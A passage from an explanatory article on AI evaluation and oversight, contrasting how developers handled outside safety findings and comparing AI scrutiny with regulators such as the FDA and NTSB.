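A finding that Anthropic considered minor took two models offline for almost three weeks, while Barton-Cooper's report about chemical weapons got an automated reply. The two cases involved different companies and dangers, but the contrast fits Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that developers respond more to outside pressure than to the severity of a finding. They point out that Anthropic opened its NDA-free channel for reporting hacking risks after the government intervened, and still has no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons.

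### What other industries require

Export controls are a crude way to make a developer improve a filter. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* also concludes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

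Some of these mechanisms are much milder than a ban. The US Food and Drug Administration can order a recall of dangerous food, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can only recommend changes. Still, the law requires the Department of Transportation to respond in writing within 90 days to any recommendation it receives from the board. An AI developer under a similar duty would have to say whether it accepted a finding, what it had changed and how others could check.

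A duty to respond would probably be manageable for developers if it covered only significant findings. The Belfer Center counted 179 in 42 months, or about four a month for the whole industry. If the duty covered every evaluation, developers could object that anyone can publish one and that answering them all would waste their time. Someone would have to decide which findings are significant, and companies would dispute some of those decisions.

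A better objection is that food inspectors have established tests and AI evaluators don't yet. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. This is a strong argument against forcing a company to withdraw a model because of one outside test, but a weaker one against requiring the company to reply, since it could use the reply to explain why the test was wrong.
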